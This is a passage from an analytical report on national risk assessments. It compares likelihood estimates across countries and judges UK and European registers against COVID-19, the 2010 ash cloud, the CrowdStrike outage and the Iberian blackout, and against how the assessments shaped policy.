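The highest and lowest figures differ 2,600-fold for the same reactors, and the likely errors in both come from the assessment methods rather than from differences between countries. The accident record probably overstates the danger from a modern plant, because Chernobyl's design had faults that most reactors don't share. The model probably understates it, because engineers' predictions for nuclear plants have been too low in the past.

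Wilson and a co-author quote a Swiss likelihood of 1 in 70,000 for volcanoes and a British one of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. If these are all yearly chances, the British estimate is 3,500 to 17,500 times the Swiss one. But the British range exactly matches the band for a likelihood score of 4, which today covers five years for natural hazards. If the quoted range also covers five years, the British yearly chance is 1.0 to 5.6 per cent, or about 700 to 3,900 times the Swiss one.

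Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the assessments used different scenarios. The UK government's *Volcanic eruption* describes an eruption that severely disrupts flights for up to 15 days, with the greatest risk coming from Iceland. An Icelandic eruption closed much of Europe's airspace for several days in 2010. Such eruptions happen far more often than once in 70,000 years, so the Swiss experts must have been estimating a much rarer event. Kohler's own baseline was about once in 3,000 years for a very large eruption in Europe, at least the size of Pinatubo's in the Philippines in 1991.

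Solar storms are the clearest case, because the chance of a storm on the Sun is the same for every country. In 2015 Switzerland estimated that a storm of a certain strength would occur once in 80 years, but in 2020 it estimated once in 1,700 years for the same strength. That change lowers the chance of such a storm within five years from 6.1 to 0.3 per cent, which would reduce its score on the British scale from 4 to 2.

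The Federal Office for Civil Protection (2020) attributed the change to new scientific findings. Later research on carbon in tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common than scientists had thought, so the estimate could rise again. Britain's 2026 register gives severe space weather a 5–25 per cent chance within five years. That is at least 17 times the Swiss figure from 2020, though the two scenarios may assume storms of different strengths.

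Countries' assessments would differ even if they all used the same method. A country near Iceland gets more volcanic ash, and one that imports much of its electricity in winter is more vulnerable to a power shortage. Governments could make these differences visible by agreeing on one likelihood for an event, such as a solar storm of a given strength, and then separately estimating how much harm it would do in their own countries. Most now publish only the combined result.

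### How large a pandemic?

In Britain's pandemic scenario, up to 50 per cent of the population falls ill, while in Switzerland's an unknown pathogen infects 25 per cent. The difference in illness is larger than these figures suggest because some infected people never have symptoms. If a third of infections cause none, about 17 per cent of the Swiss population falls ill, a third of the British share. If 1 per cent of those who fall ill die, there are up to five deaths per thousand people in the British scenario and fewer than two in the Swiss one.

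There is no reason to expect a new virus to spread so much less in Switzerland. The gap comes mainly from the scenario rule, since Britain plans for the worst plausible pandemic and Switzerland for a serious but not worst-case one. Both rules are defensible, but a Swiss hospital that wants to know how bad a pandemic could become should also look at the British scenario.

Assessors can also disagree about the same past pandemic. Kohler found that some had lowered the severity they assigned to historical pandemics to allow for modern medicine. This is reasonable for the 1918 influenza, because doctors then had no antibiotics to treat the bacterial pneumonia that often followed it. But the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement, and antibiotics would help less against a virus that killed people directly.

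Even countries that agreed on the scenario could score it differently, because their scales stop at different points. According to Wilson and a co-author, Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched the harm from COVID-19. A pandemic ten times as bad would get the same score as COVID-19 in all nine countries. Kohler warned that the standard five-by-five matrix can lead readers to underestimate risks with extreme impacts.

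### What European governments report

The European Union has been trying to make its members' assessments comparable since 2009. Pursiainen and Rød tested how far it had succeeded. They found only eight of the 31 assessments in public sources in a usable form, and scored each against the Commission's guidelines. Finland's assessment covered a wide range of hazards but never clearly defined risk. Italy's concentrated on well-known natural hazards and did not meet the criterion of considering all kinds. Most of the eight countries recognised that risks cross borders, but none had assessed cross-border risks comprehensively.

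Pursiainen and Rød called their scoring subjective and thought the published assessments were probably better than average. Some new editions also relied on older assessments. Finland's 2019 edition, for example, described trends in likelihood and impact but did not update the 2015 assessment.

The European Commission reviewed a larger group in September 2025. Of the 37 countries in the EU's civil protection scheme, which includes several countries outside the EU, 32 had sent reports. Iceland, North Macedonia, Moldova, Türkiye and Ukraine had not. Ukraine was at war, and Moldova was still preparing its first assessment. Seven countries reported after an extended deadline, the last in June 2025. Nearly a third of the reports lacked an adequate summary, and Malta only confirmed its findings from 2015.

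The Commission counted how many countries reported using particular methods:

| Method | Countries, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Analysing the vulnerability of areas, sectors or people | 23 |
| Considering cascades in at least one scenario | 21 |
| Using scenarios that combine several risks | under a third |
| Considering vulnerable groups | 10 |

Many governments ask how badly a flood would damage a power station (first row), but far fewer report asking whether elderly or disabled people could escape the flood (last row). Only a few countries, including Belgium, stated the period that their likelihoods covered.

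These counts are based on what governments wrote in their reports, so they may miss work that a country did but didn't mention. They may also overstate how much a country does, because one cascade in a single scenario was enough to count. The 21 countries include Belgium, which links most of its risks, but would also include a government that only noted in one scenario that a storm could cut off the power.

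The OECD's earlier study, *National Risk Assessments* (2018), examined twenty of its member countries. It described societies as increasingly complex and interconnected, and presented national assessments as a way to support decisions under those conditions. Five years later, most European governments still reported assessing one risk at a time. The two studies cover different countries, so comparing their results would not give a trend, but they do show that recognising the problem had not been enough to change the usual method.

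The Commission found that more than ten countries had changed their methods or scenarios since 2020, and that four more planned to. Several had added security threats after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sixteen countries named climate change as a main cause of future risks.

Trends in which risks countries report need careful interpretation. Fewer countries now report earthquakes as a key risk than in earlier rounds, although Europe's geology has not changed. The number of countries reporting animal and plant diseases fell from 24 in 2018 to 18 in 2020, and stayed at 18 in 2023, when more countries belonged to the scheme (European Commission, 2025). A government may leave out a risk because the danger has shrunk, because something else now seems more urgent, or because officials have moved it to another category.

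### One assessment for the whole European Union

In March 2025 the Commission launched a preparedness strategy. Its first key action was a comprehensive assessment of risks to the Union as a whole, due by the end of 2026. The assessment is meant to cover many kinds of hazard and draw on all existing standards.

A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, examined 47 current and emerging risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*. The study also explored what counts as a cross-border risk and how to treat unlikely events with very large impacts. PEER's *How can we prepare to face the risks of today* explains that the researchers drew on 38 reports from EU institutions, scientific publications and consultations. They also built on a 2024 analysis involving more than 60 experts. They recommended that planners consider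 climate tipping points. The world could pass at least five of these if it warms by more than 1.5 °C.

The study supports the development of a common framework, which comes before scoring the risks. Scoring will be harder because the Commission can't simply combine the national results. For example, one country might put the yearly chance of a severe nuclear accident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, the 10,000-fold gap that Kohler found. The ordinary average of the two is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. Neither average would mean much if one country had counted every reactor in Europe and the other only its own.

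The Commission would do better to ask experts for one European estimate of each shared event and let national governments judge the harm at home. It would also have to look for shortages that no national assessment can show. For example, ten countries may each plan to import electricity or borrow firefighting aircraft from their neighbours in a crisis. Each plan could be sensible on its own, but all ten would fail in a summer when the whole region was short of both.

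## Have national assessments foreseen what happened?

Comparing countries' assessments shows where they disagree, but not which is right. Later events provide some evidence, though less than people tend to assume after a disaster.

### A fair test

Suppose a government gives an event a 3 per cent chance of happening within five years, and it happens. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the country unlucky. If critics had put the chance at 15 per cent, the event was five times as probable on their estimate, which is a good reason to take them more seriously but doesn't prove them right. Five years without the event would be even weaker evidence for either side, because both estimates made that the likely outcome.

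When a listed risk occurs, that doesn't prove its score was right either. An assessor could list every imaginable danger, give each a 5–25 per cent chance, and claim to have foreseen whichever one happened. As with forecasters, scores have to be tested by checking many of them together. If a register gives 40 risks a 5–25 per cent chance of happening within five years, between two and ten of them should happen in that time. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as an occurrence, because a power cut in one county is not the national failure that the scenario describes. Long records allow such checks for a few common hazards, as in the Swiss validation study, but not for most risks in a register.

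A single disaster is more useful for finding out what kind of mistake the assessors made. There are four main possibilities:

- The risk was missing from the list.
- The risk was on the list, but the scenario described an event that needed different preparations.
- The scenario was suitable, but the likelihood was badly wrong.
- The assessors treated the risk separately and missed its links with others.

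It is only fair to judge the edition that existed before the event, by what its authors could have known then.

### The pandemic Britain expected

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, Britain's assessments described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). Norway and Switzerland also ranked a pandemic among their greatest risks before 2020.

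The likelihood estimate was reasonable too. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year in a briefing, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. That comes to 14 per cent over five years, in the middle of the 5–25 per cent band the government uses for a pandemic today.

The scenarios were much worse. Britain had only two for human infectious diseases, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other emerging disease. The table compares the 2019 versions with what happened in the UK:

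| | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 32.8 million ill | 2,000 ill | most of the population infected, over several years |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | more than 230,000 by the end of 2023 |
| Countermeasures | left out of the estimate | basic contact tracing controls the outbreak | lockdowns and later vaccines reduced the toll |

COVID-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people as officials had assumed in their scenario for diseases other than influenza. They had based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak of this sort "likely" but declined to estimate the impact further.

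The influenza scenario's 820,000 deaths exceed the actual toll, but the scenario assumes no effort to slow the disease. In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain from an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic. The influenza scenario was a fairly good guide to the scale of the disaster.

The assessment was a poor guide to how the government could respond. Officials had planned for a disease that would make half the country ill and for one that contact tracing would quickly stop. They had no scenario in which mass testing, isolation and restrictions could slow a disease that could spread as widely as influenza.

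A rule in the assessment's method probably contributed to this gap. According to the method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials tried to avoid "multiple scenarios with very similar consequences" in the 2019 assessment. They could leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. A coronavirus pandemic could easily have looked like a less likely version of an influenza pandemic, and officials did assume that their influenza scenario represented all pandemics well enough.

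Some witnesses told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe nobody could reasonably have expected. The Inquiry rejected this because two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had occurred recently. It considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable and called the lack of such a scenario "a fundamental error". I think the Inquiry was right about the type of disease, though nobody could have predicted when it would appear or how deadly it would be.

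### What else the Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found five flaws in the assessment, including that it relied on a single scenario and that officials planned to cope with mass illness rather than prevent it. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials were inconsistent in using the assessment to make decisions about prevention. He raised the subject twice more in 2014. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only partly agreed with the criticism about prevention, because he thought a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

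A scenario that leaves out countermeasures shows how much harm they would have to prevent, but planners also need a second estimate that includes them. If a testing system could halve the 820,000 deaths, the 410,000 deaths prevented would be the main argument for building it. Officials who estimate only the uncontrolled pandemic never have to work out how many deaths such a system could prevent.

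The assessment also missed links between risks, including those created by the government's own response. Under the 2019 method, risk owners were asked to name linked risks, but only single events were scored. In July 2019 the next chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, warned Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, that it didn't capture such links well enough. Hammond agreed to explore this. Britain went into lockdown less than a year later, and a government board noted in April 2022 that lockdown partly explained a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. The board called the lack of a full assessment of such measures "a significant gap".

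The influenza scenario also dealt poorly with vulnerability. It had a short section on vulnerable groups, but officials looked mainly at age and existing illness and paid little attention to other factors, such as poverty. The assessments for the UK's individual nations did not correct this. Scotland's 2018 assessment mainly replaced British population figures with Scottish ones, Wales had no national register, and Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and the pandemic.

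The fifth flaw was that officials had not connected the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as test and trace people on a large scale.

Much of the Inquiry's evidence comes from people who already knew what had happened, and some had reason to say that they had warned of the problem or that nobody could have known. The letters from 2013, 2014 and 2019 are stronger evidence because they predate the pandemic. They support the findings on prevention and links particularly well. The case against the single scenario rests more on hindsight, although an official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already expressed unease about the use of worst-case scenarios.

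### What the government changed

The Inquiry recommended a new approach to risk assessment. The UK government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations and accepted that officials should not rely on a single worst-case scenario. But according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, ministers made a more modest promise to "reference variations and additional scenarios more prominently" in later updates.

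By July 2026 the government had made some of the recommended changes:

| Recommended change | Made by July 2026? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios | partly | a more general pandemic scenario and variants of some risks, but still one worst case for most |
| Prevention and mitigation | little public sign | the 2025 pandemic scenario still left out countermeasures |
| Combined effects of several risks | partly | owners identify links, but the register has no combined scores |
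| Long-term risks | yes | a separate analysis, which owners of acute risks must take into account |
| Effects on vulnerable people | mostly | new guidance, an expert panel and a tool that covers selected risks |
| The country's capabilities | partly | a separate internal assessment, and work on a pilot that combines the two |
| Assessments for each nation | partly | registers for Wales and Northern Ireland, with a Scottish assessment in development |

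The pandemic scenario's figures have changed little since 2019, although the Cabinet Office made the scenario more general in the 2023 register by replacing influenza with an unknown pathogen, "disease X". The health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (DHSC, March 2026) gives the 2025 register's figures for an uncontrolled respiratory pandemic as half the population ill and 840,000 deaths. The 2019 influenza scenario had the same share ill and 820,000 deaths.

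The Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, including contact, contaminated food and insects. Health planners have more detail than the public register provides. The 2025 edition of the UKHSA's health assessment, published in June 2026, has separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic and diseases that spread in other ways. The agency did not assess disease X because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. That is reasonable, but British officials had a similar expectation about influenza before 2020.

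The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, its reply to the report, says that the classified assessment gained a "Linked Risks" section after 2022. Software may also help. In July 2025 the UK government reported that it was developing a tool to analyse connections between risks, though only Cabinet Office teams could use it at the time. Departments have a weak obligation to identify such connections. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security* that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compounding risks, whereas risk owners "must" provide evidence about chronic ones.

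The largest change would be to assess several scenarios for each risk. A review is considering this, but it will not affect assessments until 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended the change in September 2021, so if officials act on the advice, they will have taken more than five years to do so.

### The ash cloud of 2010

Britain's national risk register did not include volcanic ash when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across Europe in April 2010. Authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days, and airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights.

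Scientists already knew about the danger. Icelandic volcanoes erupt every few years, and in 1982 a British Airways jet temporarily lost all four engines after flying through ash near Indonesia. The most likely reason for the omission is that officials looked at recent emergencies at home, and no ash cloud had closed British airspace since the start of the jet age. In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the government needed to bring scientific advice into risk assessment much earlier.

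Under the rules of the time, aircraft had to avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Within a week, regulators and engine makers agreed that aircraft could fly safely through low concentrations, and most of the airspace reopened while the volcano was still erupting. Much of the disruption therefore depended on a safety rule that officials could have reviewed years earlier by asking engine makers how much ash was safe. Adding "volcanic ash" to the list of risks would not have been enough without that review.

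The 2012 register added volcanic eruptions and distinguished between two kinds. An explosive eruption like the one in 2010 mainly affects aviation, and airlines have to prepare for the ash. A gas-rich eruption, like that of Laki in Iceland in 1783, can spread a sulphurous haze that makes people ill across Europe, so hospitals need to prepare for it.

### The IT outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024 the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. In Britain, airlines cancelled flights and many family doctors lost access to patient records. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), then in force, had entries for cyberattacks but none for an accidental failure of software used across many sectors.

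So this risk was missing too, but planners were better prepared for it than they had been for the ash. A hospital that has practised working on paper after a cyberattack can do the same after a bad update. The main difference is in recovery, because technicians can start repairing computers as soon as they know what is wrong with an update, while after an attack they must first make sure the intruder has gone.

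The outage also showed that many doctors, airlines and broadcasters used the same supplier, a link that separate assessments would have missed. An airline estimating the chance of its own computers failing had no reason to ask whether doctors' computers would fail on the same day.

The UK Government mentioned the outage in its foreword to the 2025 register and added an entry for "digital resilience failure" in 2026. The ranges of likelihood and impact that Infosecurity Magazine reported for that entry may honestly reflect what officials know, but they are so wide that almost nothing that happens in the next five years could show the entry to be wrong.

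### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out, and telephone networks and card payments failed in many places. Most customers had power again within a day.

Britain's register already included a national power failure, with a catastrophic impact and a low likelihood. Of the three shorter cases, British officials had anticipated this one best. Their scenario did not depend on the exact cause. That helped, because investigators for Europe's grid operators found that rising voltage had never before played such a part in a blackout on the continental grid. An estimate based only on the causes of earlier blackouts would have missed this cause.

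The Iberian blackout is weaker evidence about the likelihood of a long outage. The UK government warns of outages that last several days and spread to water, fuel and communications, but the Iberian one ended before it could cause long shortages of water or fuel. The blackout proves that a modern European grid can fail completely, but not that a failure lasting several days is more likely than officials had thought. The 2026 edition still describes the likelihood as low. That may be right, although an unfamiliar fault in another grid is also a reason to doubt how completely engineers understand their own.

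### One scenario or several?

Katharine Hammond gave the Inquiry practical reasons for using one scenario per risk. Officials could not plan for everything, she argued, so the country needed good general capabilities that it could adapt quickly. Several pandemic scenarios would also have required more staff than her unit had. With seven dimensions of impact, Britain's 87 risks need 609 scores if each has one scenario, and 1,827 if each has three. Departments have to find evidence for every score, and experts have to check it.

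Using a single scenario for each risk also makes risks easier to compare, because every department follows the same rule. If the matrix showed three points for each risk, a minister could choose whichever one suited their argument.

People can mistake the scenario for a forecast. Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried about this in 2010. According to Civil Service World, the former cabinet secretary Lord Sedwill told the Inquiry that something similar slowed the government's response to COVID-19, because officials concentrated on how likely the worst case was and thought too little about what would probably happen.

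Adding scenarios would not necessarily have helped. If officials had assessed three influenza pandemics, with 50,000, 250,000 and 820,000 deaths, they would have done three times the work and still not considered a disease that testing and isolation could slow. Assessing one influenza scenario and one coronavirus scenario would have taken less work and been far more useful. A second scenario is worth adding when it would lead people to prepare differently.

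By that standard, pandemics and volcanic eruptions need several scenarios. A national power failure probably doesn't, because a hospital that can manage for several days without the grid can also manage for one. More cyberattack scenarios would not have helped with the CrowdStrike outage unless somebody had thought of a cause other than an attack. Ash and faulty software were missing from the list, and officials find missing risks by asking a wider range of people what could go wrong.

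Britain could keep one scored scenario for each risk, so that the matrix stays readable, and briefly describe alternatives that would change the plan. For diseases, the five routes of transmission are a sensible starting point. Officials could describe what would happen for each route with and without countermeasures, which would take ten short descriptions rather than ten full assessments. The 2019 rule against similar scenarios would also need to change, because two diseases can kill the same number of people and still require different laboratories, drugs and laws.

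These four events are a biased sample because people hold inquiries into failures, not into winters when the storm scenario worked well. They show that a single scenario can fail badly, but not how often it does. The government could learn more by comparing every serious emergency with the scenario written for it. The Cabinet Office lists eight incidents that needed a response from several departments in the year to July 2026, including three named storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and record June heat. None was on the scale of COVID-19, but a few years of such comparisons would show which scenarios regularly leave out something that responders need.

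## Do national assessments change what governments do?

Even an accurate scenario doesn't help if nobody acts on it. When COVID-19 arrived, British officials had a stockpile of protective equipment and a draft law ready because they had planned for pandemic influenza. But they had not finished acting on most of the lessons from a major influenza exercise.

### From a score to a decision

In the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Britain's public spending watchdog examined the preparations for an influenza pandemic. Officials had ranked this as the country's greatest non-malicious risk since 2008. The high ranking could affect decisions by several routes:

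| Route | What happened for pandemic influenza |
|---|---|
| Planning assumptions | it was one of the main risks behind a quarter of the assumptions in the 2019 assessment |
| Stockpiles | the government stored protective equipment, which it used against COVID-19 |
| Exercises | more than 5,000 people took part in Exercise Winter Willow in 2007 |
| Laws | officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act |
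| Local plans | all 38 local resilience forums in England listed it as a significant risk |
| Budgets | no clear case |

Departments did not act on other parts of the same assessment. It warned in 2019 that an influenza-type pandemic could disrupt education, but the education department's emergency team was set up for local events such as floods. The government also lacked detailed plans for supporting people's jobs or for shielding those most at risk.

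The preparations matched the scenarios closely. For dangerous infections other than influenza, officials expected few patients, and the health service opened four specialist centres for airborne diseases with two beds each. However, this doesn't prove that the assessment led to them. The health department wrote an influenza plan in 2005, the year of Britain's first national assessment, and based it on World Health Organization guidance. Many other countries also planned for influenza and for no other pandemic. The same scientific opinion probably shaped both the ranking and the plans.

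The evidence that assessments change decisions is stronger when officials say beforehand that they will use the results. According to Lidén, the Dutch government requested its 2019 assessment specifically to inform that year's national security strategy. The UK government announced in 2025 that any risk whose impact score rose substantially would become a priority for national exercises. The loss of drinking water rose to the maximum score in 2026, so it should now be a priority. If officials hold an exercise on it, that will be a clear case of a score changing a decision.

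### How the Swiss use their assessment

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection gives three examples of organisations using its national analysis. The first is KATAMED, the national network for disaster medicine. Its staff used the expected numbers of dead and injured in selected scenarios, and the length of each disaster, to work out the effects on hospitals. They then chose priorities and developed measures for a national action plan.

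The Swiss railways, SBB, use the scenarios to check their planning assumptions, choose protective measures and design exercises. Their head of security, Patrick Wittwer, attended the workshop on attacks with conventional weapons and found it useful partly because he met people he would need in a crisis. The canton of Graubünden used the national hazard list and method to update its own risk analysis, and also adopted the practice of holding workshops with experts from different fields.

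The office chose these satisfied users for its own brochure, so their accounts can't show how common such use is. But they describe what people did with the scenarios, which is better evidence than a count of downloads. KATAMED's account is the most convincing because its staff needed casualty figures and found them in the scenarios.

Since the 2020 analysis, Switzerland has drawn up new quota plans for rationing electricity during a shortage. Experts therefore no longer expect rolling blackouts or a sudden grid failure in this scenario, and they have significantly lowered their estimate of the damage. A shortage is still one of the country's two greatest risks because it remains likely and would affect so many people.

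So the policy changed the assessment, but the reverse is less certain. The 2020 analysis had ranked electricity shortages among the greatest risks, which gave officials a reason to act. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the energy crisis that followed gave them another, and they might have written the quota plans without any national analysis. A cabinet paper from before the invasion that cited the ranking as a reason for the plans would be good evidence that the ranking influenced them.

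### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from British governments, health services, local forums and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise was set in the seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis committee.

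The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons. For example, hospitals and care homes could not expand quickly enough, and hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into a care system that would itself need a lot of help.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, so officials had completed at most eight before the pandemic. The Scottish Government had done better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic began.

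Work on pandemic influenza slowed well before it stopped. A committee of ministers discussed the subject in February 2017 and never met again. The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work by early 2018. By August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 ministers gave the board another year, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

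The immediate reason for that gap was Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. By March 2019 Hammond's unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to no-deal planning. But the board had already missed its first deadline, and the Inquiry concluded that it would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer. The preparations for leaving also helped in 2020, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains.

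Completing all 22 lessons would have given Britain more hospital and care capacity, but not a system for mass testing, because the participants never practised stopping the virus from spreading. Ministers had noticed part of this gap and, at their meeting in February 2017, asked officials to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission, but the board's work plan left these out.

An earlier exercise came closer to what was needed. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine and proposed 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had controlled its own outbreak. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and nobody wrote the briefing.

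Few people outside government could ask what had happened to these proposals. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and learned of Exercise Alice through the Inquiry in 2022. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said hearing about the readiness board had reassured him that everything was in hand.

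### Does the money follow the ranking?

The National Audit Office recommended that departments review how they prioritise funding for resilience, which suggests that the government did not have a clear understanding of this in 2021. The auditors also found no sign that ministers had agreed before COVID-19 how much pandemic risk they would accept. Without such a decision, officials may not know how much preparation is enough, even if they know that a pandemic is the largest risk.

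The top ranking could mean little in practice. Between 2009 and January 2020, for example, the government's health research institute committed about £3.8 million to nine studies that scientists had designed in advance and could start as soon as a new disease appeared. That is about £380,000 a year, from an institute that spends more than £1 billion a year.

A rough calculation suggests that this was too little. By July 2021 the expected cost of Britain's COVID-19 measures was £370 billion. If a pandemic that expensive had a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, the average cost would be £11.1 billion a year. Research that reduced this cost by 0.1 per cent would be worth £11.1 million a year, 29 times what the institute was spending on these studies. Most pandemics might cost less than COVID-19, but the conclusion would change only if they cost far less.

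Spending doesn't have to match the ranking exactly, because some large risks are expensive to reduce and some small ones are cheap. The Cabinet Office's planners told the auditors they also worried about discouraging private preparation, since a business that expects the government to rescue it may not buy insurance. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which monitors Britain's public finances, argued in 2021 that the government must balance preparing for particular disasters against keeping its ability to borrow when an unexpected one happens. Both are reasons to spend less on some risks than their scores alone would justify, but neither explains why cheap preparations for the top risk went unfinished.

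Pandemic planning cost little money, and most of it was poor. In February and March 2020, a government working group reviewed 76 pandemic plans from departments and other public bodies and judged 82 per cent of them unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Only nine plans had mostly or fully dealt with the loss of suppliers or partner organisations. Exercise Winter Willow had already shown in 2007 that coordination with partners was poor.

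The government sometimes used the ranking as an excuse. In 2016 a parliamentary committee asked for a strategy on emerging infectious diseases that would set out the priority threats and the funding for each. The government did not commit to publishing one. It replied, among other things, that every edition of the register had listed these diseases as a significant risk.

There is less evidence from the rest of Europe. In 2025 the European Commission found "information gaps" between the key risks that countries had identified and the measures they reported for addressing them. Some governments may have done nothing about a risk they ranked highly, while others may have acted without reporting it. The reports are too incomplete for the Commission or the public to tell which happened.

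### The Resilience Action Plan

Britain's current programme dates from July 2025. The Resilience Action Plan has three objectives: to keep assessing how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. A year later the Cabinet Office reported on its progress:

| Subject | Done by July 2026 | Still promised |
|---|---|---|
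| Pandemics | the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and a new strategy | a report on the exercise, in winter 2026 |
| War | a home defence programme | a national exercise in 2027, and updated plans for how departments would respond to attacks |
| Energy and transport | a cyber security strategy for the energy sector | wider resilience strategies for both sectors, in 2026 |
| Households | a website with advice | new advice and a publicity campaign lasting several years |
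| Local areas | five posts for chief resilience officers | filling the last of the five, and regular reviews of forums by their peers |
| Duties of departments | no new statement | a list of what lead departments must do, and a review of the main emergency law by March 2027 |

Some of the promised work has been delayed. The government planned to publish the list of departments' duties by the end of 2025 but later postponed it to autumn 2026. The foreword to the progress report mentions the transport strategy as if it were already published, but the body of the report says it is still to come.

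The pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, is also behind the timetable the Inquiry recommended, which was a report within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied that a report on a large national exercise could take up to a year. It planned to hold PEGASUS between September and November 2025, so a report in winter 2026 would come about a year or more after the exercise. But officials used the early findings in the pandemic strategy of March 2026.

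Most of the finished work consists of documents, new posts and exercises. These may well be necessary, but the government already had plenty of documents and a readiness board before 2020. A hospital that can open more beds than before, or a laboratory that can process more tests, would be better evidence of progress. The plan also gives little evidence of whether the ranking affects spending, since many of its measures are meant to help in any emergency.

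### Who decides what counts as a risk?

If a ranking does influence policy, it matters who made it. Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argued in 2012 that national assessments present political choices as objective results. When those choices appear as points on a diagram, readers may mistake them for measurements and not think to question them.

Their second objection is that nobody has asked the people the government is trying to protect. Lidén quotes their complaint that assessments make claims to protection "on behalf of the civil population, but not by the civil population". They called this an unwarranted form of paternalism.

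People disagree about whether terrorism is a problem of war, crime, religion, mental health or social exclusion, and Lidén points out that experts do too. A government might respond with soldiers, police officers, doctors or youth workers, depending on which view it takes. Officials can score an attack's likelihood and impact correctly without discussing which view to take, and a department that owns the risk will tend to favour the responses it can provide.

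Some governments have tried to involve the public. For Ireland's 2023 assessment, Dublin City University surveyed people about the main national risks while experts discussed them in focus groups. Since 2025, Britain has published a yearly survey of how people see risks. But the Cabinet Office describes its planned "national conversation" mainly as a way to explain threats and the reasons for spending more on defence, which is closer to a publicity campaign than to consultation.

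A survey answers the objection only if the replies can change the assessment. Officials could, for example, use the replies to set the weights for different kinds of harm.

The best defence of national assessments is that governments rank risks with or without them. A minister who pays for airport security and not for hospital beds has put one risk ahead of another. If officials write the ranking down, critics can at least find the assumptions they disagree with. Experts may also pay attention to dangers that the public has forgotten. Lidén notes that European assessments consistently warned of pandemics while public attention was on terrorism. But experts miss dangers too, and the World Economic Forum's survey-based report on global risks failed to highlight pandemics.

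This defence is stronger for Switzerland, which publishes its detailed scores, than for Britain, which keeps much of its evidence secret.

### Who makes departments act?

Departments have little reason to pay for measures that mainly benefit other departments, so several reviewers have proposed ways to make someone responsible for the whole risk.

One option is a stronger central unit. The UK government chose this for disasters that affect the whole country, and the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on each of them with the responsible department. In a national power failure, the energy department would work to restore the supply, other departments would look after their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. Internal plans set out when the Cabinet Office should take over. This keeps the specialists in charge of their subjects, but the central unit Britain already had before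 COVID-19 had no authority to formally check departments' plans, and it moved more than half of its own staff to other work.

A chief risk officer would give ministers and Parliament one person to question. The House of Lords committee that examined extreme risks in 2021 proposed such a post for the whole government, and the five local resilience officers apply a similar idea on a smaller scale. But an officer with no control over budgets might do little more than write warnings, and Hammond's clear warning about resources in 2017 didn't keep the work on schedule.

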